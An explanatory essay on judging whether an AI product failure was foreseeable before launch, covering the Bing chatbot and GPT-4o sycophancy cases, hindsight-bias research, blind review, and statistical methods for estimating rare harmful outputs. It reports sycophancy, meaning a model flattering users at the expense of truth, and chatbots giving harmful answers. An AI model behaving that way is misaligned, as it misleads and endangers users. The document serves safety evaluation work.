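# Judging whether a post-release AI failure was foreseeable before launch

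## What does it mean to say that an AI failure was foreseeable?

An AI failure is foreseeable if the people who released the product could have identified the failure before launch. The question arises because companies release chatbots and other AI systems to millions of people while still learning how those systems behave. When a system fails publicly, the developer usually says that only real use could have revealed the problem, and critics answer that the company knew and launched anyway.

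Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post of February 2023, is an example of the first statement. Microsoft had just opened a new chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group, and it reported that users could provoke the chatbot into an unintended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. Microsoft argued that it had to build such a product with its users because "this can't be done solely in the lab". The second statement followed OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic (it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of truth or their interests), and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* took OpenAI's own testing record as a sign that it had released the update too early. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was to trust automated measurements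 over the misgivings of human testers.

Both statements can be partly true of the same event. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) contains evidence for each. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and some expert testers had reported that the new version felt slightly off. But nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, the automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update liked it.

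The two claims also need different proof. "They knew" means that someone had identified the problem, which one dated document can establish. "Only real use could show this" means that no test or trial the developer could reasonably have run would have caught the problem, so the claim is false if even one practical test would have caught it. Neither claim is true in the many cases where the company did not know about the problem but could have found out.

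### How a model reaches the public

OpenAI's account of its ChatGPT updates gives the usual order of events, which starts with training. Engineers fine-tune a base model, which has learned to predict text, on examples of good answers. Then they apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

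Pre-deployment evaluation covers any test of a model's abilities or behaviour before release. In 2025, OpenAI's evaluations included automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, as well as sessions in which experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it felt. Separate safety evaluations could block a launch but dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. For its most advanced models and risky new kinds of product, the company also used red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system misbehave to find its faults before others do.

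OpenAI then ran a limited trial using an A/B test, which gives two versions of a product to different users and compares what they do. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. After the trial, it released the update to everyone and watched the results.

A developer can learn from real users before general release by running a limited trial, a stage that is easy to overlook when contrasting "the lab" with "the real world". OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) gives an example from the early days of GPT-3, the language model that the company began offering to outside developers in 2020. OpenAI feared that propagandists would use it to write long misleading articles, so it capped the length of the output. Laboratory exercises had not corrected this view of the risk, but a pilot study did so without a general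 release. It showed that the caps had little effect on violations of OpenAI's rules, and the company came to think that short posts might be the greater danger.

The line between a trial and a release is sometimes debatable. Microsoft called its Bing launch a limited preview, though it included people in more than 169 countries.

### Iterative deployment

Iterative deployment means releasing AI systems in successive steps and using what happens in public use to make the next ones safer. In its 2022 retrospective, OpenAI claimed that two years of real-world use had brought insights it could not have gained otherwise. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), the company said that it works to prevent foreseeable risks before deployment, but that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse the technology. It therefore releases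 systems gradually to a steadily widening group and improves them as it learns. It also said that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it.

In March 2025, OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it had once expected human-level AI to arrive suddenly. On that view, a developer should treat each present system with outsized caution, so OpenAI had held back GPT-2, an earlier language model, for fear of malicious use. It now expected a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, in which the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It therefore concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It added that deployment gives society time to adapt and brings people the benefits sooner.

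The newsletter writer Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, accepts the policy at present levels of capability, provided the developer also uses it to work out when to stop. He would allow bolder steps where the company keeps the model on its own servers and can switch it off.

In 2023, OpenAI distinguished foreseeable risks, which it would prevent before release, from others, which it would learn about from use. If a developer that holds to this distinction is accused of carelessness over a failure, it has to show that nobody could reasonably have found the risk behind it beforehand, not just point to iterative deployment in general.

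### Four grades of foreseeability

"Foreseeable" covers several quite different situations, and four grades keep them apart.

- *Foreseen*: someone in the organisation had identified the failure before launch, and a record shows it.
- *Foreseeable in kind*: people could have identified the type of failure before launch, with knowledge and methods then available at reasonable cost.
- *Foreseeable in extent*: they could also have estimated its frequency or severity to a useful accuracy.
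- *Deployment-only*: no reasonable test, trial or limited release could have taught the lesson before general release.

Suppose a pharmacy chain launches a chatbot to answer customers' questions about their medicines. A month later, newspapers report that the bot has been telling people who missed a dose to take two at once. The cases below all involve this same failure but differ in the history behind it.

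In one history, a pharmacist on the test team filed a ticket three weeks before launch, reporting that the bot agrees to a double dose if the customer insists. Regardless of what its managers later remember, the company had foreseen the failure.

Suppose there had been no ticket and nobody at the company had thought of the problem. The failure would still have been foreseeable in kind. The leaflet in many medicine boxes warns against this mistake, researchers had already published work on chatbots that give in to insistent users, and two testers with a list of the fifty best-selling drugs would have found the fault in an afternoon.

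Whether the extent of the failure was foreseeable depends on what a trial could have measured. Suppose the pharmacy chain could have run the bot for a month with 2,000 ordinary customers and read the transcripts, and five of those customers would have received the bad advice. At that rate, a general release to 400,000 customers would produce about 1,000 cases in the first month, with a range of roughly 300 to 2,300 because the sample is small. The estimate is crude, but even at the low end, the managers would have expected hundreds of customers to receive the bad advice. If the chain could have run the trial only with its own pharmacists, the managers would have learned much less, because pharmacists do not ask the questions that worried customers ask.

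A history in which the failure arises only in deployment is harder to construct. Suppose the bot gives correct advice in every test and in the trial. After launch, thousands of customers post its answers on the web, some in garbled form. The bot consults web pages, finds the garbled versions and starts to repeat them. The two thousand customers in the trial would never have posted enough to cause this. But a critic could object that any engineer might have expected a bot with web access to retrieve text about itself. In that case, the type of failure was foreseeable and only its extent was hidden.

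The grades can overlap, because a developer can foresee a type of failure without foreseeing how common it will be. The pharmacist's ticket shows that someone foresaw the failure, but not whether it would affect ten customers or ten thousand. OpenAI's staff made the same distinction in 2022, when they described some misuse of GPT-3 that they had not anticipated and some that they had anticipated but had not expected to be so common. Their first risk assessments had given little attention to cases such as spam for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies. A developer who reports both kinds of surprise as things that "only deployment could teach" blurs the distinction between them.

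The verdict also depends on how broadly one describes the "kind" of failure. Nearly every chatbot failure is foreseeable if the description is "the chatbot may give harmful answers", but none is if the description has to match the conversation word for word. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much this choice can change the verdict. It checks whether the companies involved in 1,901 AI incidents had warned investors of that type of risk in their filings with the US securities regulator. With 24 types of risk, the companies had given a prior warning in 44.8 percent of cases, and in 50 percent they gave none either before the incident or in the next filing. The share without any warning fell to 42 percent with seven broad categories, and to 26 percent when any mention of any AI harm counted.

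Almost half of the valid matches rested on a general warning about the company's AI as a whole. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had disclosed the relevant type of risk before Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die in November 2024, but a sentence in an annual report is poor evidence that anyone working on Gemini had identified that behaviour. A sensible description of a risk is specific enough that somebody could have used it to write a test or build a safeguard, such as "agrees to a double dose when the customer insists" rather than "may be inaccurate".

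All of this has to rest on evidence from before the launch, since an outcome looks more predictable once people know it.

### Who knew, what they could have prevented, and whether they should have launched

The grades cover only what someone could have found out. Who knew, whether anyone could have prevented the failure, and whether the launch was wrong are separate questions, though public arguments tend to treat them as one.

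"The company knew" may mean that one employee knew, that the organisation knew, or that the answer was in the research literature. The petroleum industry strictly separates the first two, according to *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* by Collman, Rogero and Brewer. The paper is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Writers in the series speak only for themselves. A risk is "Known" if the organisation has formally documented it and management has either signed off on it or adopted a plan to reduce it. Otherwise it is "Unknown", even if someone on the staff was aware of it. Investigators of accidents and near misses try to turn Unknown risks into Known ones.

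By this standard, the double-dose risk remains Unknown until a manager acts on the pharmacist's ticket. The company is still at fault, but for having no way to get a tester's observation to the people who make decisions, rather than for deciding to accept a danger. A reader who learns only that "an employee had warned them" cannot tell which of the two happened.

The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017) sorts surprising accidents into events unknown to everyone, events known to others but missing from the company's own risk assessment, and events that the company had identified but thought too improbable to matter. The association says that the company in one sense foresaw an event of the last sort, because its analysts had predicted that it could occur, and in another sense did not, because they had not considered it probable. In terms of the grades, they foresaw the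 kind and misjudged the extent. The association also insists that a surprise is always relative to particular people at a particular time. A major accident somewhere in the oil industry within ten years may be quite likely, but it can still surprise the crew of the platform where it happens. Similarly, being confident that some chatbot will fail badly this year is not the same as foreseeing the failure of a particular chatbot.

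A whole field can also be wrong. According to the association, experts believed until about 1960 that natural gas could not explode in the open air. Experiments supported this belief, but they used too little gas, and later trials with larger quantities disproved it. Nobody had foreseen such explosions, but whether they were foreseeable depends on whether someone could reasonably have paid for a larger trial sooner. People who dispute whether an AI company tested enough are arguing about the same question.

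A company can foresee a failure without being able to prevent it. In 2023 OpenAI knew that ChatGPT sometimes stated falsehoods. It had reduced the problem and tried to warn new users that answers might be inaccurate, but it could not have prevented every such error without withholding the product. A company can also limit the damage from a failure it never imagined if it watches closely and can restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

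A company may be justified in shipping a product with a foreseen risk if the harm is small, the benefit is large, users know what they are getting and there is no easy remedy. According to *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace*, the philosopher Van de Poel treats the introduction of any new technology as a kind of experiment on society, whose risks people learn only gradually. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* draws on the ethics of clinical trials to set conditions that developers should meet in such experiments unless stronger moral reasons override them. On this approach, a launch can be wrong even if nobody could have predicted the harm, for instance because the developer exposed far more people to the technology than were needed to learn about its risks.

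A developer can be at fault for not knowing about a problem. A practitioner whose team had built tests for AI misbehaviour argued in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that OpenAI had not run the right tests on the GPT-4o update and should certainly have had one for sycophancy, while leaving open what such a test would have shown. OpenAI's account confirms that it had no launch test tracking sycophancy, even though its published rules for model behaviour explicitly discouraged it. Courts similarly ask what a developer should have known. A company that never tested for a behaviour can truthfully say it did not know about it, but that is a weak defence when testing would have taken little effort and the company's own rules already discouraged the behaviour.

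## How does knowing the outcome distort the verdict, and what corrects it?

Anyone who judges a developer after a failure knows that the failure happened, which the developer did not know at launch. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning of it. It favours the critics' claim that the company should have seen the problem coming. The people responsible for a failure are prone to the opposite error because they have reason to call it unforeseeable, so an investigator has to correct for both errors.

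### Readers who know the ending

The classic demonstration is Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). He gave students in Israel a description of about 150 words of an event they were unlikely to know, such as the campaign the British in India began against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. The campaign could have ended in a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the description. Each of four other groups also read a sentence that presented a different ending as the true one, so three of these groups received a false ending. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the description.

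In one run, students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8 percent chance on average, while students who had read that the British won gave it 57.2 percent. Across six runs with four different events, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Expressed as odds, the estimates roughly doubled.

The ending also changed which facts the students thought important. The description mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after severe setbacks. On a seven-point scale, students who believed the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78, compared with 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 among those given no ending. Similarly, when someone searches a company's files after a failure, knowing what went wrong can make a tester's vague remark look like a crucial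 warning.

Asking people to disregard the outcome hardly helped. When Fischhoff told 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing it, the average rise was 9.2 points. When he asked another 94 to guess how students elsewhere had answered without knowing the outcome, the rise was 8.7 points. This last task is the closest to judging a developer, because a reviewer also has to work out what somebody else could have expected.

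It is reasonable to revise a probability estimate somewhat after learning the outcome. Fischhoff imagines a judge who has come across four identical campaigns, two of which the Gurkhas won. Another Gurkha victory would justify an estimate above 50 percent. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, argues that courts have neglected outcomes as possible evidence of the earlier risk and the quality of the decision.

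Suppose a reviewer thinks a launch's risk of serious failure is equally likely to be 2 percent or 20 percent. If the launch fails, the reviewer should become about 91 percent confident that the risk was 20 percent. The reviewer then knows more about how risky the launch was, but still has to find out whether the developer could have worked that out beforehand.

### How large and how reliable is the effect?

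Researchers usually measure the effect by dividing the gap between two groups' averages by the spread of individual answers. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome. They tested 890 people and found a mean difference of 0.60 on this measure. At that size, the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 73 percent of those who do not.

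In another attempt at the same experiment, Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between judgements made with and without the ending. Their preprint, *Hindsight Bias*, reports a difference of only 0.12 when all the comparisons are pooled. The confidence interval in the abstract runs from 0.07 to 0.37, which is lopsided around that estimate, so one of the figures may be a misprint. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists another failed replication, by Pinto (2024). Both studies also looked at depressive symptoms and may come from one project, so they may not count as independent evidence.

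Two reviews found that hindsight bias is real but moderate. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and reported a correlation of 0.17, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and reported a standardised difference of 0.39. These results are similar, because a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a standardised difference of about 0.35 between groups of equal size.

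Guilbault and colleagues also found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for real events and case histories, so the overall average may overstate the bias in a case like a product launch. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated what share of people would make a different decision because of the bias. Their estimates ranged from zero to somewhere between 7 and 27 percent, depending on how familiar the task was and what people learned about the outcome.

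### A flood before and after it happened

The bias can matter greatly when a yes-or-no decision depends on a probability. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) had 76 Stanford undergraduates listen to a recorded hearing of about half an hour, with slides. In the scenario, the city of Duluth has built a drawbridge. The river could flood if ice or debris catches under the bridge in winter, but an operator could prevent this by raising it. An operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do about $1,000,000 of damage, so the students were told to favour the operator only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood exceeded 10 percent.

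One group heard the evidence at a planning meeting, before the city had decided whether to hire a winter bridge operator. Another heard almost the same evidence at a trial, after the city had chosen not to hire one, a barge had lodged under the bridge, and the river had flooded a bakery. Only 24 percent of the first group (6 of 25) would have hired the operator, but 57.7 percent of the second (15 of 26) held the city liable for not having done so. Both groups had seen an internal warning, a memorandum in which the city's own disaster commission recommended that it consider a winter operator, but most of the people who did not know about the flood still thought the precaution too expensive.

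The sample was small, and Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may be more inclined to assign blame in a trial than in a planning meeting. They point out that the trial group also gave higher probabilities for a flood, but some participants may have decided first and then chosen a number on the side of 10 percent that supported their decision. Those who favoured the operator put the chance at about 16 percent before the flood and 18 percent after it, while those who opposed the operator gave about 7 percent in both settings.

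### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) divides the bias into three components. Memory distortion is misremembering one's own earlier predictions, inevitability is the belief that the event had to happen, and foreseeability is the belief that one could have predicted it oneself.

A reviewer who asks what a developer could have known is likely to start with what the reviewer would have noticed. In Fischhoff's experiments, people's guesses about others closely resembled their answers about themselves, so a reviewer who overrates their own foresight will also expect too much of the developer.

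Knowing the outcome can distort witnesses' memories. Fischhoff describes a study in which people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union and later tried to recall their predictions. When they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had. A former employee who recalls giving a firm warning may have written a mild one, so it helps to look for the original message.

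People also remember having insights earlier than they did. Roese and Vohs report an experiment in which participants watched an event unfold, estimated its outcome repeatedly and later tried to recall those estimates. They accurately remembered the pattern of their growing confidence but placed each step too early. The events lasted less than a minute, so we don't know how large the shift would be over several weeks. Even so, an investigator should check whether a concern people remember having in the final week of testing actually arose in the first week of public use.

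### Judging the decision by its result

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known when it was made. In the five studies reported in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), undergraduates judged other people's medical decisions and gambles. The students understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker. They still rated the thinking as better and the decision maker as more competent when the result was good.

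The first of these studies had only 20 participants. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated it with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version of the outcome. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* lists the replication as successful.

Unlike hindsight bias, outcome bias can remain even when a reviewer estimates the prior risk correctly. Suppose two pharmacy chains launch the same chatbot after the same tests, and each expects it to give dangerous advice to about one customer in 400. At the first chain, a customer follows such advice and dies. At the second, a customer who gets the same advice rings a pharmacist before taking the tablets. A reviewer might correctly put the prior risk at one in 400 for both chains and still wrongly think that the first chain's managers made a worse decision.

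### Why the people responsible claim surprise

A developer has commercial and legal reasons to say that nobody could have known, and the people involved may come to believe it. Roese and Vohs observe that someone who says "I never could have seen it coming" after a debacle is absolving themselves of blame. They cite several studies in which people showed less hindsight bias after bad outcomes than after good ones.

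Other studies found the reverse. Supporters of Benjamin Netanyahu, for instance, showed more hindsight bias after he lost Israel's 1999 election than his opponents did. Roese and Vohs suggest the difference depends on how much control people feel they have. After a setback at work, where people feel in control, they protect their self-esteem by denying that they could have foreseen the result. Bystanders to an election or a sports match have no blame to avoid and can take credit for having known all along.

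Another explanation they discuss is that looking for the causes of a bad outcome makes it seem inevitable to a person, while wanting to avoid blame makes the same person deny that they could have predicted it. A manager might therefore sincerely say that the failure had deep causes and that nobody could have spotted them.

The evidence for this self-protective error is less settled than the evidence for hindsight bias in general. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham thought that motives were probably not the main cause of hindsight bias, and Roese and Vohs illustrate the role of control with romantic and work setbacks, elections and sport. Extending the error to companies is plausible, but it is an extrapolation. If it does apply, developers and critics could honestly disagree about almost any failure, and neither side's sense of surprise would be more than weak evidence.

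Statements that go against a party's interest deserve more trust. OpenAI went against its own interest when it disclosed that its testers had misgivings about the GPT-4o update. Its statement that none of them had named sycophancy may be equally true, but it helps the company's case and so needs more support from dated records.

### Which remedies work?

Asking people to be fair does little good. Kamin and Rachlinski list earlier experiments in which researchers urged people to try harder, made the task more personally relevant, rewarded unbiased answers or warned people about the bias. None of this worked. In their own study, a third group heard the flood trial with extra instructions from the judge, who reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and told them to think of ways events could have gone differently. In this group, 56 percent (14 of 25) held the city liable, almost the same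 share as without the instructions.

The most promising method is to make people give reasons for outcomes that did not occur, which psychologists call considering the opposite. Roese and Vohs describe a 1988 experiment by Arkes and colleagues in which physicians read a patient's symptoms, considered several possible diagnoses and then learned which was correct. Some had to give a reason why each diagnosis might have been true. These physicians showed less hindsight bias than the others, but still some. Kamin and Rachlinski suspect that their own instructions failed because participants only had to imagine alternatives, not state them.

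Even this method may not reduce the bias much. Roese and Vohs call it consistently effective, but Guilbault and colleagues found that studies that tried to reduce the bias, by any method, did not have smaller effects than other studies.

The method can also backfire if people have to think of too many alternatives. In several experiments that Roese and Vohs review, participants listed either two or ten ways events could have turned out differently. Listing two reduced hindsight bias more than listing ten. Thinking of ten was hard, and participants took the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives had never been likely. The effect disappeared when the experimenters led participants to blame the difficulty on something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room. Roese and Vohs therefore recommend no more than two or three alternatives.

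Imagining that the launch had gone well tends to weaken hindsight bias, but imagining that one more test would have caught the problem can strengthen it, because a missing test gives the failure a neat cause and makes the events leading to it seem obvious. People writing about an AI failure naturally think of missing tests. A reviewer does eventually have to ask about them, but should first write down two or three realistic ways the same launch could have passed without incident.

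Expertise does not reliably protect against hindsight bias. An early review found less of the bias among experts, but the later one by Guilbault and colleagues found no relation. Roese and Vohs think experts do better in fields that give them clear and frequent feedback, such as weather forecasting. People who review AI launches rarely get such feedback.

### A blind review in steps

The surest remedy is to hide the outcome from the people judging. Wexler and Schopp proposed in 1989 that courts split negligence trials so that jurors would assess the defendant's conduct without knowing the result. Kamin and Rachlinski thought this might be the only way to remove the bias completely, but they recognized that jurors would guess from the trial itself that an accident had occurred. A review of AI launches can reduce this problem by including some that went well.

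1. *Freeze the evidence at the launch date.* A clerk who takes no part in the judging collects test reports, internal messages and published research from before the launch. The clerk follows a fixed rule, such as taking everything the test team filed in the last six weeks, because a person who picks out the "relevant" documents will be guided by the outcome. Plain documents are better than vivid reconstructions. In an experiment on traffic accidents that Roese and Vohs report, computer animation more than doubled the bias compared with text and a diagram.

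2. *Mix in comparable launches that went well.* The clerk prepares files of the same kind for, say, nine successful launches and one failed one. Reviewers can then no longer assume that every file ends badly. They also see how often successful launches drew internal warnings, which affects how much any single warning proves.

3. *Hide the outcomes.* The clerk removes product names and other details that give the case away. Each reviewer says at the end whether they recognised a launch, and the clerk sets aside the answers of those who did.

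4. *Ask for probabilities before any verdict.* Reviewers estimate the chance of several specific failures, including some that never occurred, so that the questions do not reveal the answer. Nobody tells them what probability would count as negligent. The participants in the flood study knew that 10 percent was decisive, and that may have shaped their estimates.

5. *State what reasonable tests existed.* While they are still blind to the outcome, reviewers list the tests or trials that the developer could have run, what each would have cost and what they would expect it to find. Their answers help to separate a failure that was foreseeable only in kind from one whose extent a trial could also have measured.

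6. *Reveal the outcome and compare.* A second group judges the failed launch with full knowledge of what happened. The gap between the two groups' estimates shows roughly how much hindsight has affected the judgement of this particular case.

Only parts of this procedure have direct experimental support. Fischhoff and the flood study both compared people who knew the outcome with people who did not, and the third and sixth steps rely on the same comparison. But their participants worked from a short passage or a half-hour recording, while a real file might run to thousands of pages. The fixed rule for collecting documents, the mixture of good and bad launches, the order of the questions and the list of tests are proposals that follow from these experiments but were not tested in them.

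A language model whose training data ends before the launch could perhaps act as an extra reviewer, since that data cannot contain news of the failure. An investigator would have to make sure that later training had not added the news and that the model had no access to web search. The investigator would also have to test the model's estimates on a good number of other launches, because a reviewer who does not know the outcome can still be bad at estimating risk.

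Blind review is hardest for the most famous failures, because almost everyone qualified to judge them knows how they ended. Reviewers can still use dated records and write down two or three other ways the launch could have gone. They can also check how much their verdict depends on a high estimate of how predictable the failure was. Fischhoff found that knowing an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it, so a reviewer can halve their own odds and see whether the conclusion holds. For example, someone who believes the developer should have expected a 30 percent chance of failure would ask whether they would still blame the developer at about 18 percent, which is half the odds. If they would not, the case is too close to decide by impression.

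## Which failures could testing before release have found?

Testers can find a failure before release if it is common enough to appear in the number of tests they can run, or if they know roughly where to look. Reviewers in a blind review have to list the tests a developer could have run and what each would probably have found. For failures that occur at random, they can use simple arithmetic to work out the likely results.

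### How rare a failure can a test catch?

Suppose a chatbot fails in a fraction p of its conversations, and testers hold n independent conversations with it of the kind real users have. Each conversation goes well with probability 1 − p, so all n go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The testers therefore see at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a chatbot fails in a particular way once in 100,000 conversations and testers run 10,000, they have about a 9.5 percent chance of seeing the failure. They will probably release the chatbot without knowing about the failure, which will then occur about 10,000 times in a billion real conversations.

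| Failure rate | Chance that 10,000 tests show it | Tests needed for a 95 percent chance | Failures in a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9 percent | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63 percent | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5 percent | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 percent | 3,000,000 | 1,000 |

The pharmacy chatbot gave dangerous advice to one customer in 400, a rate far above this range. Its testers would have had a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure in about 1,200 ordinary conversations.

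The same formula shows how high the failure rate p could plausibly be after n tests with no failures. Setting the chance of that result, (1 − p)^n, equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n. So 10,000 clean tests rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a failure rate above roughly 3 in 10,000. A failure rate at that limit would still produce about 300,000 failures in a billion conversations.

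Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) show in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that a test with no failures can reveal little about how often a model fails. They further trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write secure code for comparing two secret tokens. The model fails if it writes an ordinary comparison, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand attempts typically produced no failures from either the original or the retrained model, so the test could not show whether the training had helped. They needed a few hundred thousand attempts to establish that the training had made the failure rarer.

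To estimate the number of failures after release, a developer multiplies the failure rate by the expected number of queries. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this formula and compares the results under three definitions of failure. The strictest counts only harmful answers, a broader one adds answers to requests the model should have refused, and the broadest also adds gibberish. A reviewer comparing a forecast with the later failure count has to make sure that both use the same definition.

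The expected number of failures differs from the chance of at least one. If a failure occurs once in a million queries on average and a system receives a million queries a day, the expected number is one failure a day. But the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63 percent, because some days have several failures and others have none. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as equal in a footnote. The error does not affect the paper's method, but it would matter to someone estimating whether a short trial should have revealed a problem.

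All these figures hold only if somebody notices each failure and testers sample conversations at random. A grader who misses half the failures makes the failure look half as common, and the testers then need twice as many conversations. But testers can also choose conversations likely to produce the failure. A tester who asks the pharmacy bot about a missed dose and then insists on taking two tablets might see the failure in half of those conversations. The sample size needed is therefore a good defence only if the developer had no reason to test that kind of conversation in particular. It does not excuse a missing test, such as the one for sycophancy in GPT-4o.

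### Getting more out of each test

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can give a harmful answer to a question it has previously answered safely. Many safety tests ask each question only once or a few times. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to five small open models, collecting first one answer to each question and then 10,000. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the questions when asked each one once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them over 10,000 attempts. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6 percent but reached 63.9 percent, a difference between the two models that the single-answer test did not show.

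The wording of test questions also mattered. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase the questions in 25 ways that were not meant to trick the model being tested. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28 percent with the worst rewording. A tester who tried only the original wording, even thousands of times, would have had good reason to think the model safe.

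Asking every question 10,000 times takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, an established statistical method for estimating how often rare events happen. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, collect some of those answers, and correct for the alteration. For example, suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer in 100 of 1,000 attempts, and the original model is 10,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. Each answer then counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure, so the estimated failure rate for the original model is 1 in 100,000. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer attempts.

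Reichherzer and colleagues estimate the rates of rare failures by reversing the effect of safety training. They push the model back towards its state before that training and beyond, measure the failure rate where failures are frequent, and extrapolate to the finished model. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. For the Qwen3-8B models, about 1,000 graded attempts were enough to estimate rates down to roughly 1 in 100,000.

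Both methods need access to the model's internals or full word probabilities, which a developer has and most outsiders don't. They estimate the rate of a failure that somebody has already specified, so they can help judge whether the extent of a failure was foreseeable, but they cannot reveal a kind of failure nobody has thought of. Both papers date from 2026, so it would be unfair to blame Microsoft in 2023 or OpenAI in early 2025 for not using these methods. Although importance sampling is decades old, somebody still had to work out how to apply it to a language model.

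### Forecasting from the worst test results

A developer can also predict what will happen at a larger scale from the tests that came closest to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to do this. Eight of the ten researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Jones and colleagues estimate each test question's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model will respond with the unwanted behaviour. This probability is tiny for most questions and much larger for a few. In a set of 1,000 questions, the highest probability indicates what to expect from one question in 1,000, and the tenth highest indicates what to expect from one in 100. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such questions are. The points often lie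 close to a straight line, which the researchers extend to questions too rare to appear in the test.

Suppose the one-in-100 question has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the one-in-1,000 question has 1 in 10,000. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, a reduction of a third. On a straight line, it falls by another third with every tenfold increase in the number of questions. The worst of 10,000 questions would then have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. A developer could predict these probabilities even if none of the 1,000 test questions had ever produced a harmful answer.

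Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 questions for each. To save computing time, they mostly measured the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence or keyword. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72 percent were that close. The method underestimated the true value 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a standard bell-shaped curve to all scores.

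An error of a factor of ten may be acceptable when deciding whether to investigate a danger further, but it is too large if a launch depends on whether 100 or 1,000 people will be hurt. Jones and colleagues also tested the method only on deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, whereas popular chatbots answer billions of queries. They assumed throughout that users would ask the same kinds of question as the testers, and warn that the forecast depends on which questions happen to be in the test set.

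### When the forecast breaks

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analysed how these forecasts go wrong. One cause is that the highest scores lie on a curve, so a straight line runs above or below them as it is extended. A more serious problem arises when real use includes a rare and dangerous kind of input that the test set lacks. Suppose that one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test set of a million prompts will almost certainly contain no such prompt, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about 100. The line describes only the ordinary prompts, so the forecast is too low.

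Schwarzer and Niekum tested a forecast of worst-case behavior on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They measured the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tried. It was about 60 times too low in one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error.

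Schwarzer and Niekum change the model rather than the forecasting formula, because a better formula cannot help if the ordinary prompts contain no information about the dangerous ones. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, forecast the worst deployment results from the test results, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error.

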